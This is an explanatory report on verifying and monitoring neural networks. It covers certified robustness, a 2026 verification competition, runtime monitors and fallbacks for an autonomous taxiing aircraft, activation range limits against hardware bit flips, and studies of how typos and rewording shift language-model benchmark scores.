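A share p of the bell curve lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the average. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5 and about 2 for p = 0.977. The formula works because a small change to the input barely moves the cloud of noisy copies, so the old and new clouds mostly overlap and the probability of the winning answer can fall only by a limited amount. R is the size of the input change at which, in the worst case, that probability falls to one half.

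The guarantee is statistical because the user has to estimate p from a limited number of runs. Suppose σ is 0.1 and all of 1,000 noisy copies give the same answer. If p were below 0.9931, the chance of 1,000 identical answers would be less than 0.1%. The user can therefore be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.9931, which gives a radius of about 0.25. Up to one in a thousand such guarantees could rest on an overestimate of p. Ten times as many runs, all with identical answers, would increase the radius only to 0.32.

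The guarantee applies only to the vote, not to a single run of the model without noise. For large inputs, a change spread evenly over all the values must also be tiny at each one to be covered. For example, in an image with 150,528 colour values between 0 and 1, an evenly spread change of length 0.25 alters each value by 0.0006, about a sixth of the smallest brightness step in an ordinary image file. Text needs a different kind of noise, such as deleting random words, and a different formula.

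### What proof tools could handle in 2026

Developers of proof tools compare them every year in an international competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. The ACAS Xu properties have become easy to check. The organisers allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 combinations of network and property, and three tools settled all of them, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for 47. One of the three, PyRAT, needed less than three seconds for many of the proofs. In 2017, Reluplex took an average of 2.7 hours per network to prove the first property.

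Part of the improvement comes from graphics processors and part from better bounds. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, uses linear bound propagation, which describes each bound as a formula in the inputs instead of a single number. In the example with a and b, the straight line 0.5x + 0.1 is never below ReLU(x) when x is between −0.2 and 0.2. Using this line for both units gives

y ≤ 0.5(a − b) + 0.1 + 0.5(b − a) + 0.1 = 0.2

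The terms with a and b cancel, which gives the exact maximum without splitting the problem into cases. In larger networks, these terms usually cancel only partly, so α,β-CROWN also splits the problem.

The largest network in the competition was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The winner proved all 18 of the network's properties within time limits totaling six hours. Each property is a claim that small changes to certain pixel values cannot change the classification. Some properties cover changes to a single pixel, and others cover changes to all 150,528 pixel values.

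Much smaller networks can be harder to prove stable. One set of tests used two vision transformers, image models with the same basic design as language models. The tests' proposers had cut each model down to two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and had removed the easiest cases. The winner proved stability for 123 of 200 images when each pixel value could change by at most 1/255.

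Developers can train a network to make such proofs easier, but accuracy may suffer. In another set of tests, a network trained to withstand pixel changes of 2/255 classified 84% of small photographs correctly. A network of the same design trained to withstand changes of 8/255 classified 57% correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that it was both correct and stable for only 35%.

One competitor, SobolBox, treated the networks as black boxes. It sampled inputs, searched for the most extreme outputs and reported that a property held if none of those outputs violated it. It answered 157 of the 186 questions on the ACAS Xu networks, all correctly. It gave two wrong answers on a set of 21 questions about image-generating networks. Its developer describes its positive results as high-confidence but unsound, meaning they are not proofs.

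Tools that claim to prove properties can have bugs. The competition's organisers penalised eight of the 13 tools for answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner had one such answer, and Agate, a new and unfinished tool with a bug in how it handled counterexamples, had 955. Vibecheck, which came second, had none, although its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code.

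Some errors may have gone unnoticed. ACT, which came tenth, reported proofs for all 200 vision transformer images, 77 more than the winner. Because the proposers had removed almost all images for which they could find a counterexample, a false proof would probably have gone undetected. In the longer term, the organisers want tools to produce proofs that other software can check.

### Proofs about text

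None of the networks described in the competition report generates text. The closest test, safeNLP, uses two small networks that each sort sentences into two classes. One recognises when a user asks whether they are talking to a robot, and the other deals with medical questions.

A sentence has too many possible rewordings to test them all. If each word in a 20-word sentence can stay or be replaced by any of five synonyms, there are about 3.7 quadrillion versions. For safeNLP, researchers instead made a limited set of meaning-preserving changes to each sentence, including typos, changed words and rewordings by a language model. A separate model, Sentence-BERT, converted each version into a list of numbers, which the researchers reduced to 30. They then drew the smallest 30-dimensional box that contained all the versions and asked whether the small network assigned the correct class to every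 point in the box.

α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both settled all 1,080 questions, with a limit of 20 seconds each. They proved 418 and found counterexamples to 662. Each proof guarantees that the small network, with about 4,000 adjustable numbers, classifies every point in one box correctly. It does not guarantee that Sentence-BERT will put a new rewording of the sentence inside the box. A counterexample is equally hard to interpret, because the violating point may not correspond to any real sentence. The proposers suggest using verified networks of this kind as filters that screen inputs for larger models. Such a filter could be a guardrail with a proved bound, but the larger model behind it would remain unproved.

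Ladner and colleagues cite *ZonoGPT*, a 2026 paper by the developers of the proof tool NeuralSAT and a colleague, which works towards a method for verifying large GPT models. Large language models can have thousands of times as many adjustable numbers as VGGNet-16. Because they write an answer piece by piece, a bound on the whole answer would also have to account for every sequence of text the model could produce.

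### Setting limits for a taxiing aircraft

Users can also enforce a rule while the network is running. For example, software could enforce the third ACAS Xu property by rejecting a "clear of conflict" advisory whenever an intruder is close ahead and approaching. This check needs no access to the network's internal values and works for a network of any size. But it detects a fault only when it occurs in flight, and something else then has to take over.

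*Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, a 2022 conference paper by He, Schumann and Yu, presents such a monitor for a network that guides an uncrewed aircraft as it taxis along a runway. The network uses images from a camera on the wing to estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline and its heading error in degrees. A simple conventional controller uses these two estimates to steer. The researchers worked with the flight simulator X-Plane, which had also supplied the training images.

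The researchers set the limits with SYSAI, a statistical program that treats the aircraft, controller and network as one system. SYSAI starts the simulated aircraft at different positions and headings and records the result of each run, such as the greatest distance from the centreline. It uses these results to build an approximate model of which starts are safe. It then selects the most informative next run, often near the boundary between safe and unsafe starts, which saves a lot of time because each run takes about three minutes.

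The researchers counted a run as successful if the aircraft stayed within a chosen distance of the centreline. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, about half did at 40 feet, and all did at 50 feet. A 50-foot limit would therefore have caused no false alarms in these runs, but on a runway 100 feet wide, an aircraft 50 feet from the centreline is at the edge. The results show how often the system will stay within a given limit, but whether that limit is safe depends on the width of the runway. If the system can't reliably stay within a safe limit, the developers have to improve it or restrict its use.

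SYSAI also showed when and where to restrict the network's use. At 40 feet, starts to the left of the centreline succeeded much more often than starts to the right. Time of day mattered even more. The network was trained on images taken at 9 am, and its success rate was satisfactory only between about 9 am and 1 pm. Earlier images were too dark, and in the afternoon the aircraft's shadow appeared on the runway.

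A follow-up paper, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024), turned this finding into a rule that allows the system to operate only between 9 am and 2:30 pm. The 2:30 pm limit looks lenient, since the same paper reports that performance drops after 2 pm.

### Checking signals over time

A monitor that reacted to every out-of-range value would raise many false alarms, because a camera-based network occasionally produces a bad estimate, which the controller corrects for. The researchers therefore used R2U2, a monitoring program that checks signals about once or ten times a second against rules that can specify how long or how often a limit may be breached. One rule requires the heading error to stay within 10 degrees but allows breaches shorter than 2 seconds. Another could allow at most three such short breaches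 in 20 seconds. A third raises an alarm if a large heading error lasts more than 10 seconds.

The longer a heading error lasts, the further the aircraft drifts sideways. At its maximum taxi speed of 5 metres per second, a heading error of 10 degrees makes it drift at 0.87 metres per second. It moves less than 6 feet sideways in 2 seconds, but 28 feet in 10 seconds, which is most of the way to a 40-foot limit.

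He and Schumann list about 30 rules. They include:

| What the monitor checks | What a breach may mean |
|---|---|
| The network's estimates do not jump sharply between readings | The output is unstable |
| The estimates do not stay exactly the same for long | The network or camera has frozen |
| The aircraft is not far to the right and still pointing right for 10 seconds | It is about to leave the runway |
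| The position does not swing back and forth | The steering is overcorrecting |
| The camera image is not too dark, bright or blurred | The network is working outside its training conditions |

The first rule is a rate limit. The second detects the opposite fault, an output that fails to respond, which a sensitivity test would miss.

Many of the rules depend on the network's own estimates, so they miss errors that look normal. If the aircraft is 45 feet from the centreline but the network steadily estimates 5 feet, every check on that estimate passes. The monitor therefore also uses other signals, such as wheel speed and satellite navigation, although He and Schumann do not count the navigation data as verified. R2U2 can also read values from inside a network.

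Dirt on the camera lens needed a more detailed limit. The researchers placed a black square at different points in the image and found that the network still performed well with the square in most positions. The risky positions were near the horizon and close to the front wheel, areas the network may use to find the centreline. The researchers' monitor uses conventional software to locate the obstruction, compares its position with SYSAI's map of risky areas and calculates a risk score. It reacts only if the score stays too high for some time, because shutting the system down for every speck would cause many unnecessary stops.

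### Switching to a fallback

The monitor's design follows F3269, a standard from the standards body ASTM for aircraft that contain complex software. The standard assumes that nobody can fully verify the complex part, in this case the network. It surrounds that part with three simpler ones that engineers can verify:

- a monitor, written as conventional software and certified separately
- a switch that normally passes on the network's output
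- a fallback that takes over when the monitor detects a breach

For the taxiing aircraft, the fallback could be dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and direction without the camera. It could also stop the aircraft and contact a remote operator. Stopping is safe on a runway at low speed, but a fallback for an aircraft in the air has to keep it flying.

He and Schumann added a second network as an intermediate step before the fallback. The first network performed better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the image. The second was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. When dirt appears in one of the first network's risky areas, the system switches to the second network. It uses the fallback only if neither network meets the requirements. The second network is no more verified than the first, so its safety depends on the monitor continuing to check it.

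A sudden switch from one steering command to another could damage the aircraft, so the system can phase out the old command gradually. A rule also limits how often the system may switch back and forth.

All the tests took place in the simulator, so they don't show how well the limits would suit a real runway with rain, worn paint or other aircraft. They do show where the network fails and how the researchers derived the limits, but neither paper reports how often the complete monitor caught a failure in time or raised a false alarm.

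### Limits that do not depend on understanding the network

Engineers can show that an output limit works without understanding the network behind it. To prevent a stall, for example, they can limit how steeply an aircraft may pitch its nose up. An aircraft stalls when the angle between its wings and the oncoming air becomes too large and the wings lose lift. Engineers know this critical angle from aerodynamics and flight tests, and it is the same whether a pilot, a conventional autopilot or a neural network is flying. A short program between the network and the control surfaces can clamp any command that would exceed a safe angle. To show that the limit works, engineers have to verify that program, the sensors it relies on and the aircraft's response. The limit prevents only stalls, so a command within it can still steer the aircraft towards a mountain.

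Guardrails place similar limits on language models. In December 2024 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy at the University of York published a white paper on guardrails, describing them as a growing trend in discussions of AI risks. But the right limits are harder to define for a general-purpose model. The runway network has one task and produces two numbers, and the width of the runway determines which positions are dangerous. A language model might write software for one user and answer a medical question for the next, and no physical law separates safe text from harmful text.

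*What's Your Context* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with general-purpose models. These models are already part of safety-critical systems, including assistants that talk to patients and software that explains a self-driving car's decisions as it makes them. Established assurance methods apply to a system in a specific context, and the way developers build general-purpose models can be too complex to fit within one. To set an external limit for such a model, engineers would first have to choose one use for it, then find a range of outputs that is safe for that use.

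## Range limits on the values inside a neural network

Engineers can also set limits on the values that a network calculates before it produces an answer. To set them, an engineer runs the trained network on ordinary data and stores the lowest and highest values that appear in each layer or at each unit (also called a neuron), without needing to know what the values mean. Once the network is in use, a short program compares new values with the stored ranges. This requires access to the network's internals, so the owner of a closed model can do it but customers can't.

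A value outside its range may be a sign that the input is unlike anything in the training data. It may also mean that a hardware fault has corrupted the value, in which case a program can replace it.

### Warning about unfamiliar inputs

An image classifier has to assign every image to one of the classes it was trained on, even if the image belongs to none of them. A classifier trained only on the digits 0 to 4 will label a 7 as one of those five, often with high confidence. *Outside the Box* (Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling, 2019) describes a monitor that checks the values in layers near the output.

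They recorded separate ranges for each class, using only training images that the network classified correctly. In their small example, a layer has two neurons. For one class, the first neuron's values ran from 0 to 0.04 and the second's from 0.27 to 0.39. On a graph with one axis per neuron, these ranges form a rectangle, or a higher-dimensional box if there are more neurons. When the network assigns a new image to that class, the monitor accepts the answer only if the layer's values lie inside the box. It would accept the values 0.02 and 0.35, but reject 0.02 and 0.48 and report "do not know". Images of one class can produce several clusters of values, so the researchers drew a box around each cluster.

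The monitor accepts every correctly classified image used to build the boxes, but it can raise false alarms on new ones. Suppose m images set a neuron's range and a new image comes from the same source. Each of the m + 1 images is equally likely to produce the highest value, and likewise the lowest, so the new value falls outside the range with probability at most 2/(m + 1). For 6,000 images, roughly the number per digit in the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, this is 0.03%. But the monitor rejects an image if even one neuron's value is out of range, so a layer of 40 neurons can produce false alarms on up to 1.3% of images. With 1,000 images and 84 neurons, the false alarm rate can reach 17%.

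Wider boxes reduce false alarms but let more unfamiliar images through. Henzinger and colleagues enlarged the boxes by 10% for a set of German traffic signs with fewer than 1,000 training images per class. In an MNIST test with five known and five unknown digits, enlarging the boxes by 9% was enough to remove all false alarms. Checking several layers, and accepting an image only if it passed at every layer, caught more unfamiliar images but also raised some extra false alarms. The check took less than a millisecond per image.

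### Forcing stray values back

Computers store numbers as bits, which are ones and zeros. Cosmic radiation or a weak circuit can flip a bit without causing a crash, and the network then continues with a wrong number. *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) introduced Ranger, which replaces out-of-range values inside the network with the nearest recorded limit.

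Ranger relies on two properties of neural networks. In most of their operations, a larger input error produces a larger output error, so a fault usually has to be large to change the answer. Networks also tolerate small errors, so if Ranger shrinks a huge error to an ordinary size, the network can often still reach the right answer without repeating the calculation. In one example, a flipped bit changed a predicted steering angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47. With Ranger, the prediction was 156.91.

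Where the limits are placed affects how much of an error they remove. Suppose values in one layer never exceed 10, while values in a later layer can reach 1,000. An operation between the two layers picks the largest of several values from the first, and a fault there turns a 2 into 1,026. The later layer's limit would reduce this only to 1,000. Since the operation's correct output can't exceed 10 either, Ranger applies the first layer's limit to it too. This cuts the faulty value to 10 and the error from 1,024 to 8.

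Chen and colleagues recorded the ranges on 20% of the training data. They tested six image classifiers and two networks that steer cars. For each network, they used ten inputs that it handled correctly. In each trial they flipped one random bit in one value during the calculation and checked whether the final output was wrong. They ran 5,000 trials per network, or 3,000 for the slower ones. For steering, they counted errors at four thresholds, from 15 to 120 degrees, and averaged the results. They left out faults in the last layer, where range limits do not help because the values feed directly into the answer.

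| Networks | Bits flipped | Harmful errors without Ranger | With Ranger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six image classifiers | 1 | 14.92% | 0.44% |
| Two steering networks | 1 | 23.76% | 2.49% |
| Two of the classifiers | 2 to 5 | 47.55% | 0.87% |
| Two steering networks | 2 to 5 | 58.38% | 6.97% |

The percentages are shares of the trials, all of which included a fault. Steering is harder to protect because it requires an accurate number, while a classifier is right as long as the correct class keeps the highest score.

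The steering average also appears to exclude a weak result. One of the two networks, Nvidia's Dave, originally calculated the steering angle with a function that magnified small errors, and Ranger reduced its harmful errors only from 20.42% to 7.35%. The researchers then trained a new version without that function. The reported average of 23.76% is the mean of the figures for this new version (22.54%) and the other steering network (24.98%).

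*The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) raises a doubt about tests like these. In its detailed simulations of a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models, single-bit flips were a minority of bit-flip errors. Some faults also set a value to zero, which lies inside most recorded ranges, so a range limit would miss them.

### The cost of a tighter range

With the highest recorded value as the limit, Ranger made none of the eight networks less accurate and added about 0.5% more computation on average. When Chen and colleagues ran the classifier VGG16 without faults on 50,000 new images, values exceeded the limits in only five cases.

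Tighter limits catch more faults but also clamp correct values. In the new Dave network, a limit that covered 99.9% of the recorded values reduced harmful errors to 2.9%, compared with about 4.5% for a limit set at the highest recorded value, judging by the published averages. It also raised the network's average steering error without any fault from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. That error was 4.08 degrees with a 99% limit and 4.88 degrees with a 98% limit. Clamping can worsen steering on any camera image but helps only when a fault occurs, so a tight limit makes sense only if faults are common.

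The replacement value matters too. VGG16 got three of five images wrong when the researchers set out-of-range values to zero instead of clamping them. Large values are sometimes correct and important, so zeroing them does more damage than clamping them.

### Why language models are harder to limit

Language models contain some very large values even when nothing is wrong. In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 open models on the same 5,000 texts. The highest value was in the hundreds for some models and 696,320 for Google's 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. At the piece of text where this peak occurred, the median size of the values in the same layer was 31. A limit wide enough for the peak would let a typical value grow more than 20,000-fold. Model size alone did not predict the peak, so engineers have to measure it for each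 model.

Ranger's original limits do little for such models. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) tested them on Llama2-7B, a language model from Meta, by flipping bits while it solved mathematical word problems. Ranger lowered the share of flips that led to wrong answers by only 0.28 percentage points. *Global Clipper* (2024) had extended range limits to more layers in image models with the same basic design as language models. In the Llama2 test, 1.25% of flips still led to wrong answers with Global Clipper's method, compared with 0.19% with FT2's.

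FT2 also avoids recording ranges in advance, a step that took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on one GPU, depending on the model and data. It takes the limits from the values that occur while the model produces the first piece of each answer, widens them, and applies them to the rest of that answer.

Recorded ranges may also be a poor match for the questions users ask. Sun and colleagues recorded limits on other material, such as tweets and programming tasks, and applied them to a model answering general questions. Even with no faults, the share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81 percentage points, though these figures are rough because the sample was only 50 questions. Without protection, a single flipped bit spoiled only about 0.9% to 3% of answers, and most answers involve no flipped bit. Badly matched limits would therefore probably cause more errors than they prevented.

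FT2 leaves the first piece of each answer without this protection. Sun and colleagues found that faults at that stage had little effect overall. But Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, found that when models answer multiple-choice questions, this stage is the most fragile to calculation faults, because the first piece of text is usually the answer. They suggest generating that piece twice and comparing the results.

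### How one bit turns 0.5 into 10³⁸

FT2 and Ranger deal with faults in calculations and assume that error-correcting codes protect the memory. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) addresses memory faults, which can corrupt more bits at once than the usual codes can repair. The paper cites Meta's training of a Llama 3 model on 16,384 GPUs, where uncorrectable memory errors caused 72 interruptions in 54 days, an average of one every 18 hours. At that rate, a single GPU would have one about every 34 years.

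The damage from a flipped bit depends on its position. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which has one bit for the sign, eight for an exponent e and seven for a fraction m between 0 and 1. Apart from a few special cases, the value is

±2^(e − 127) × (1 + m)

For 0.5, the exponent e is 126, which is 01111110 in binary, and the fraction is zero. Flipping the first exponent bit gives 11111110, or 254, which changes the value to 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸. Flipping a fraction bit changes a value by at most half its magnitude, so the largest such flip turns 0.5 into 0.75.

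RangeGuard divides all possible values into a small number of ranges and gives each range a number, its range identifier. Typical GPU memory has 16 spare bits for every 256 bits of data, which can hold eight 32-bit values. Repairing one fully corrupted 32-bit value exactly would take at least 64 spare bits, but repairing its 4-bit identifier takes only eight. RangeGuard therefore protects the identifiers instead of the values:

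1. When the GPU writes eight values to memory, RangeGuard finds their identifiers and calculates 16 check bits from them. It stores the values and the check bits but discards the identifiers.
2. When the GPU reads the values, RangeGuard works out the identifiers again. If a value has moved to another range, its identifier no longer fits the check bits.
3. An error-correcting code recovers the original identifiers of up to two such values. RangeGuard replaces each corrupted value with a representative value from its original range.

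In a simple version of RangeGuard with four ranges, all magnitudes below 2 share one range, whose representative value is 0.5. If a fault turns 0.75 into 2.6 × 10³⁸, RangeGuard returns 0.5, so the error is only 0.25. If a fault turns 0.5 into 0.75, the value stays in the same range, so RangeGuard does nothing. Ko and colleagues designed it this way because networks tolerate small errors and the few check bits are better used to catch large ones. In their tests on Llama-3.2-1B, bit flips in the sign and fraction had no significant effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong.

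RangeGuard can also catch errors that Ranger misses. If an error changes 0.5 to 8 in a layer where 8 is an ordinary value, Ranger accepts the new value, but RangeGuard detects the change because the check bits record which range the value started in.

### How many errors the models withstood

Ko and colleagues first flipped random bits in the stored numbers of an image classifier, ResNet-50, and two language models. The classifier's accuracy stayed the same up to one wrong bit in a billion (10⁻⁹) and was close to zero in most runs at 10⁻⁷. Llama-3.1-8B was already less accurate at 10⁻¹⁰ and did no better than guessing at 10⁻⁹. Ko and colleagues put the gap at two to three orders of magnitude. They then used a more realistic mix of faults, including clusters of up to 32 bits:

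| Model | Error rate at which accuracy drops sharply without protection | Error rate up to which RangeGuard keeps it near normal |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | about 10⁻⁸ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Llama-3.2-1B | about 10⁻¹⁰ | 10⁻⁶ |

Ko and colleagues suggest that the design of language models preserves and amplifies extreme values, but size probably explains part of the gap between the language models and the classifier. Llama-3.2-1B handled about 157 billion 16-bit numbers in each trial, so an error rate of 10⁻¹⁰ means about 250 flipped bits. ResNet-50 is much smaller, so it has far fewer flips at the same rate.

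Single flips usually do much less damage. Huang and colleagues flipped one random bit per run in three language models on 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks with longer answers. Later layers often corrected errors from earlier ones, so faults in the last three or four blocks of layers were the most harmful. The number format may also have limited the damage. Huang and colleagues mainly used float16, which has only five exponent bits, so one flip can raise 0.5 to at most 32,768. Even in bfloat16, accuracy collapsed in only 10 of 100 trials when Ko and colleagues flipped the first exponent bit of an average of 1.5 values per trial in Llama-3.2-1B.

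RangeGuard's ranges also have to fit the model. When Ko and colleagues set the ranges for values much smaller or larger than the model's own, accuracy under faults fell sharply. With suitable ranges, the extra checking slowed programs by only 0.008% on average in a simulated GPU.

A system with time to repeat a calculation can do so instead of guessing a replacement value. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes checks for language model training that repeat a suspicious step before the model updates. The checks raised one false alarm in 1,628 fault-free steps. They detected 71% of the faults injected into a Llama model and 63% of those in a Qwen model, but about 42% when a fault affected only ten values.

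### Why learned mistakes pass

Range limits repair damage to a network's calculations, but they do not make an undamaged network more accurate. When no faults were present, the classifier ResNet-18 got 62.66% of images right both with and without Ranger. Only SqueezeNet improved, by 0.004 percentage points, or two images in 50,000.

Range limits usually miss a learned mistake because the recorded ranges come from the same network that makes the mistake. Suppose a language model's training data repeatedly gave the wrong year for a treaty. When the model repeats that year, its internal values may be just as ordinary as when it gives a correct one. Ranger would then have no out-of-range values to clamp. RangeGuard checks only whether values have changed range in memory, so it would leave the calculation unchanged.

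The *Outside the Box* monitor can catch some wrong answers from an undamaged network when an unfamiliar input produces unusual values. But Henzinger and colleagues point out that values inside a class's box do not prove that the input belongs to that class. An unfamiliar image can land in the box by chance, and so can a familiar one that the network misclassifies. To catch the unfamiliar images that land in the box, they suggest running a second detection method alongside the monitor.

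## How much typos and rewording change language model answers

Customers of a closed language model can reword a question and see whether the answer changes, even though they can't set limits on the model's internal values. Researchers run this sensitivity test on a large scale with benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. They change the prompt (the text given to the model) without changing its meaning, then compare the share of correct answers before and after. Because they know the right answers, they can tell whether a change makes the model less accurate or only makes it answer differently.

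*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), an influential early test, changed only the formatting of prompts, such as capital letters, spacing and the punctuation after a label. In the most extreme case, the accuracy of Meta's LLaMA-2-13B differed by 76 percentage points between two equivalent formats. But across 53 tasks, each tested with ten random formats, the median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. Formatting could also change which model scored higher. If either LLaMA-2-13B or the larger LLaMA-2-70B won by at least 2 points in one format, there was a 14% chance that the other would win by at least 2 points in another.

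Their tool, FormatSpread, looks for the best and worst formats without running every format on every question. It tries formats on small batches of questions and tests those that seem most extreme on more questions. It needs only a model's outputs, so Sclar and colleagues could also use it on OpenAI's closed GPT-3.5. Testing 320 formats cost less than 10 dollars per task on average, and the median gap between the best and worst formats was 6.4 points.

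### The changes in Brittlebench

Those models are now obsolete. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer ones with a wider range of changes. The researchers worked at Meta, and the latest version of their paper dates from 23 October 2026. They used four groups of changes:

| Group | Changes |
|---|---|
| Word-level changes | Typos, missing common words, split or merged words, extra spaces |
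| Padding | Five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt |
| Added text | A persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase |
| Rewording | Different words, different sentence structure or a free paraphrase, all written by GPT-4o |

Some of these changes are large. By default, the typo setting picks each word with a probability of 50% and then changes each character in the chosen words with a probability of 50%, which produces more typos than most people make.

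Romanou and colleagues counted a change as meaning-preserving if the correct answer stayed the same and the question kept all the information needed to answer it. Three experts checked samples of the four riskiest changes: typos, missing common words, split words and merged words. GPT-5 then checked 2,400 examples and passed all but five (99.8%). GPT-5 and the experts agreed in 94% of cases. The failures included split phrases such as "greater than" and missing words such as "of" in a statement about quantities. One weakness of this check is that the judges saw the original question next to the changed one, which makes a garbled sentence easier to understand. The models under test did not have the original.

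### What happened to the scores

The main results come from six multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, science, mathematics and logic. The prompts contained no worked examples. The models could reason in writing but had to put their final answer inside a marker that software could find. Romanou and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.5 at temperature 0 and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. The other six were open models from Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families. The table shows accuracy on the unchanged questions and the drop, in percentage points, for the most harmful change in each group.

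| Model | Unchanged accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Added text | Rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
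| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

The paper's headline figure is an average drop of up to about 21%. This matches the result for Llama 3.1 8B, whose accuracy fell 21.6 percentage points, from 43.5% to 21.9%, with quotation marks around the prompt. Padding had little effect on the two commercial models.

The table shows the worst change in each group, so it overstates the effect of a typical change. The six word-level changes lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 3.2 points on average and GPT-5's by 5.5. Claude Opus 4.5 lost most from extra spaces (6.5 points), while GPT-5 lost most from typos (9.3). The results also varied a lot between benchmarks. The 95% confidence interval for the table's word-level drop is 4.2 to 10.1 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.1 to 17.2 for GPT-5, so the table doesn't show which model is less affected by messy text.

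Combining changes usually lowered accuracy more than making a single change. Some pairs lowered Qwen3 8B's accuracy on the general knowledge benchmark MMLU by about 45%. The order in which the researchers applied the two changes also affected the results.

Scores fell most in programming. On the benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes reduced Qwen3 32B's score from 37.2% to 0.9%. The model copied damaged words into its code, and a program with a variable named "numbe r" fails even if its logic is right. The meaning check covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks, and splitting a variable's name arguably changes the task.

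Romanou and colleagues also report that a single change altered the ranking of models in 63% of cases, counting only the six open models. An altered ranking can mean just that two neighbours swapped places, which happens easily when models are as close as the two 70B Llamas. Rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, measures how much the order shifted. One swap of neighbours among six models gives 0.94, and three separate swaps give 0.83. Typos averaged 0.82. Quotation marks and line breaks changed the order most, averaging 0.67 and 0.63.

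### Dividing the variation between questions and wording

Average accuracy can hide unstable outputs, because a change may turn some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right. Romanou and colleagues therefore divided the variance of the scores into two parts. Item difficulty is the variation between questions, since a model finds some easier than others. Prompt sensitivity is the variation within a question when its wording changes. The brittleness score is the share due to wording:

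brittleness = prompt sensitivity / (item difficulty + prompt sensitivity)

Take an invented test with four questions in two wordings, where 1 is a right answer and 0 a wrong one.

| Question | Wording A | Wording B | Average | Variance within the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

1. Accuracy is 50% in both wordings, so a comparison of averages finds no effect.
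2. Prompt sensitivity is the average of the last column: (0 + 0.25 + 0.25 + 0) / 4 = 0.125.
3. Item difficulty is the variance of the four question averages around 0.5: (0.25 + 0 + 0 + 0.25) / 4 = 0.125.
4. The brittleness score is 0.125 / 0.25 = 0.5.

Half the questions flipped between right and wrong, although the model's accuracy did not change at all.

Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open models and more than a quarter in the commercial ones. This share, the brittleness score, can be high even when few answers change. A model that answers 98 of 100 questions correctly in both wordings and flips on the other two, once in each direction, would score about 0.5, although only 2% of its answers flip. This may be why MMLU, where many models now do well, had one of the highest brittleness scores among the benchmarks. Someone choosing a model should also look at the share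 of answers that flip.

The score can also miss instability. It records only whether an answer is right, so a model that changes from one wrong answer to another appears stable.

### Separating wording from repeat variation

Romanou and colleagues ran each condition only once, so the main confounder is repeat variation. Suppose wording has no effect in the four-question example, and the model gets questions 2 and 3 right half the time. If the tester runs each wording once, then in one test out of four both questions will flip and the brittleness score will again be 0.5. The researchers acknowledge this and call their prompt sensitivity figure an upper bound.

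Repeat variation raises accuracy about as often as it lowers it, so it can't explain a drop of several points over thousands of questions. But it inflates the number of flips and the brittleness score, and it can reorder models that are nearly tied. *MARO* (2026), a paper on answering questions about Korean policy reports, cites earlier evidence that repeat variation can change model rankings even under settings meant to prevent such variation.

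How much wording matters depends on the task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) used many repeats of each prompt to separate the variance due to prompts from the variance between repeats. For originality, prompts accounted for 36% of the variance and repeat variation for 11%. For fluency, which in creativity tests usually means the number of ideas, prompts accounted for only 4% and repeat variation for 34%. With a single run per prompt, the repeat variation in fluency would have looked like strong prompt sensitivity.

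Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, offer a way to separate the two. Their method, distribution-based perturbation analysis (DBPA), works on closed models and needs no correct answers:

1. The tester collects several answers to the original prompt and the same number to the changed prompt.
2. Software uses a second neural network to score how similar any two answers are.
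3. The tester compares the similarities among the original answers with the similarities between original and changed answers. The first set shows the repeat variation, and the difference between the two sets is the effect size.
4. Software shuffles all the answers into two new groups at random, many times over, and recalculates the effect size each time. If random groups rarely differ as much as the real ones, the change to the prompt probably had an effect.

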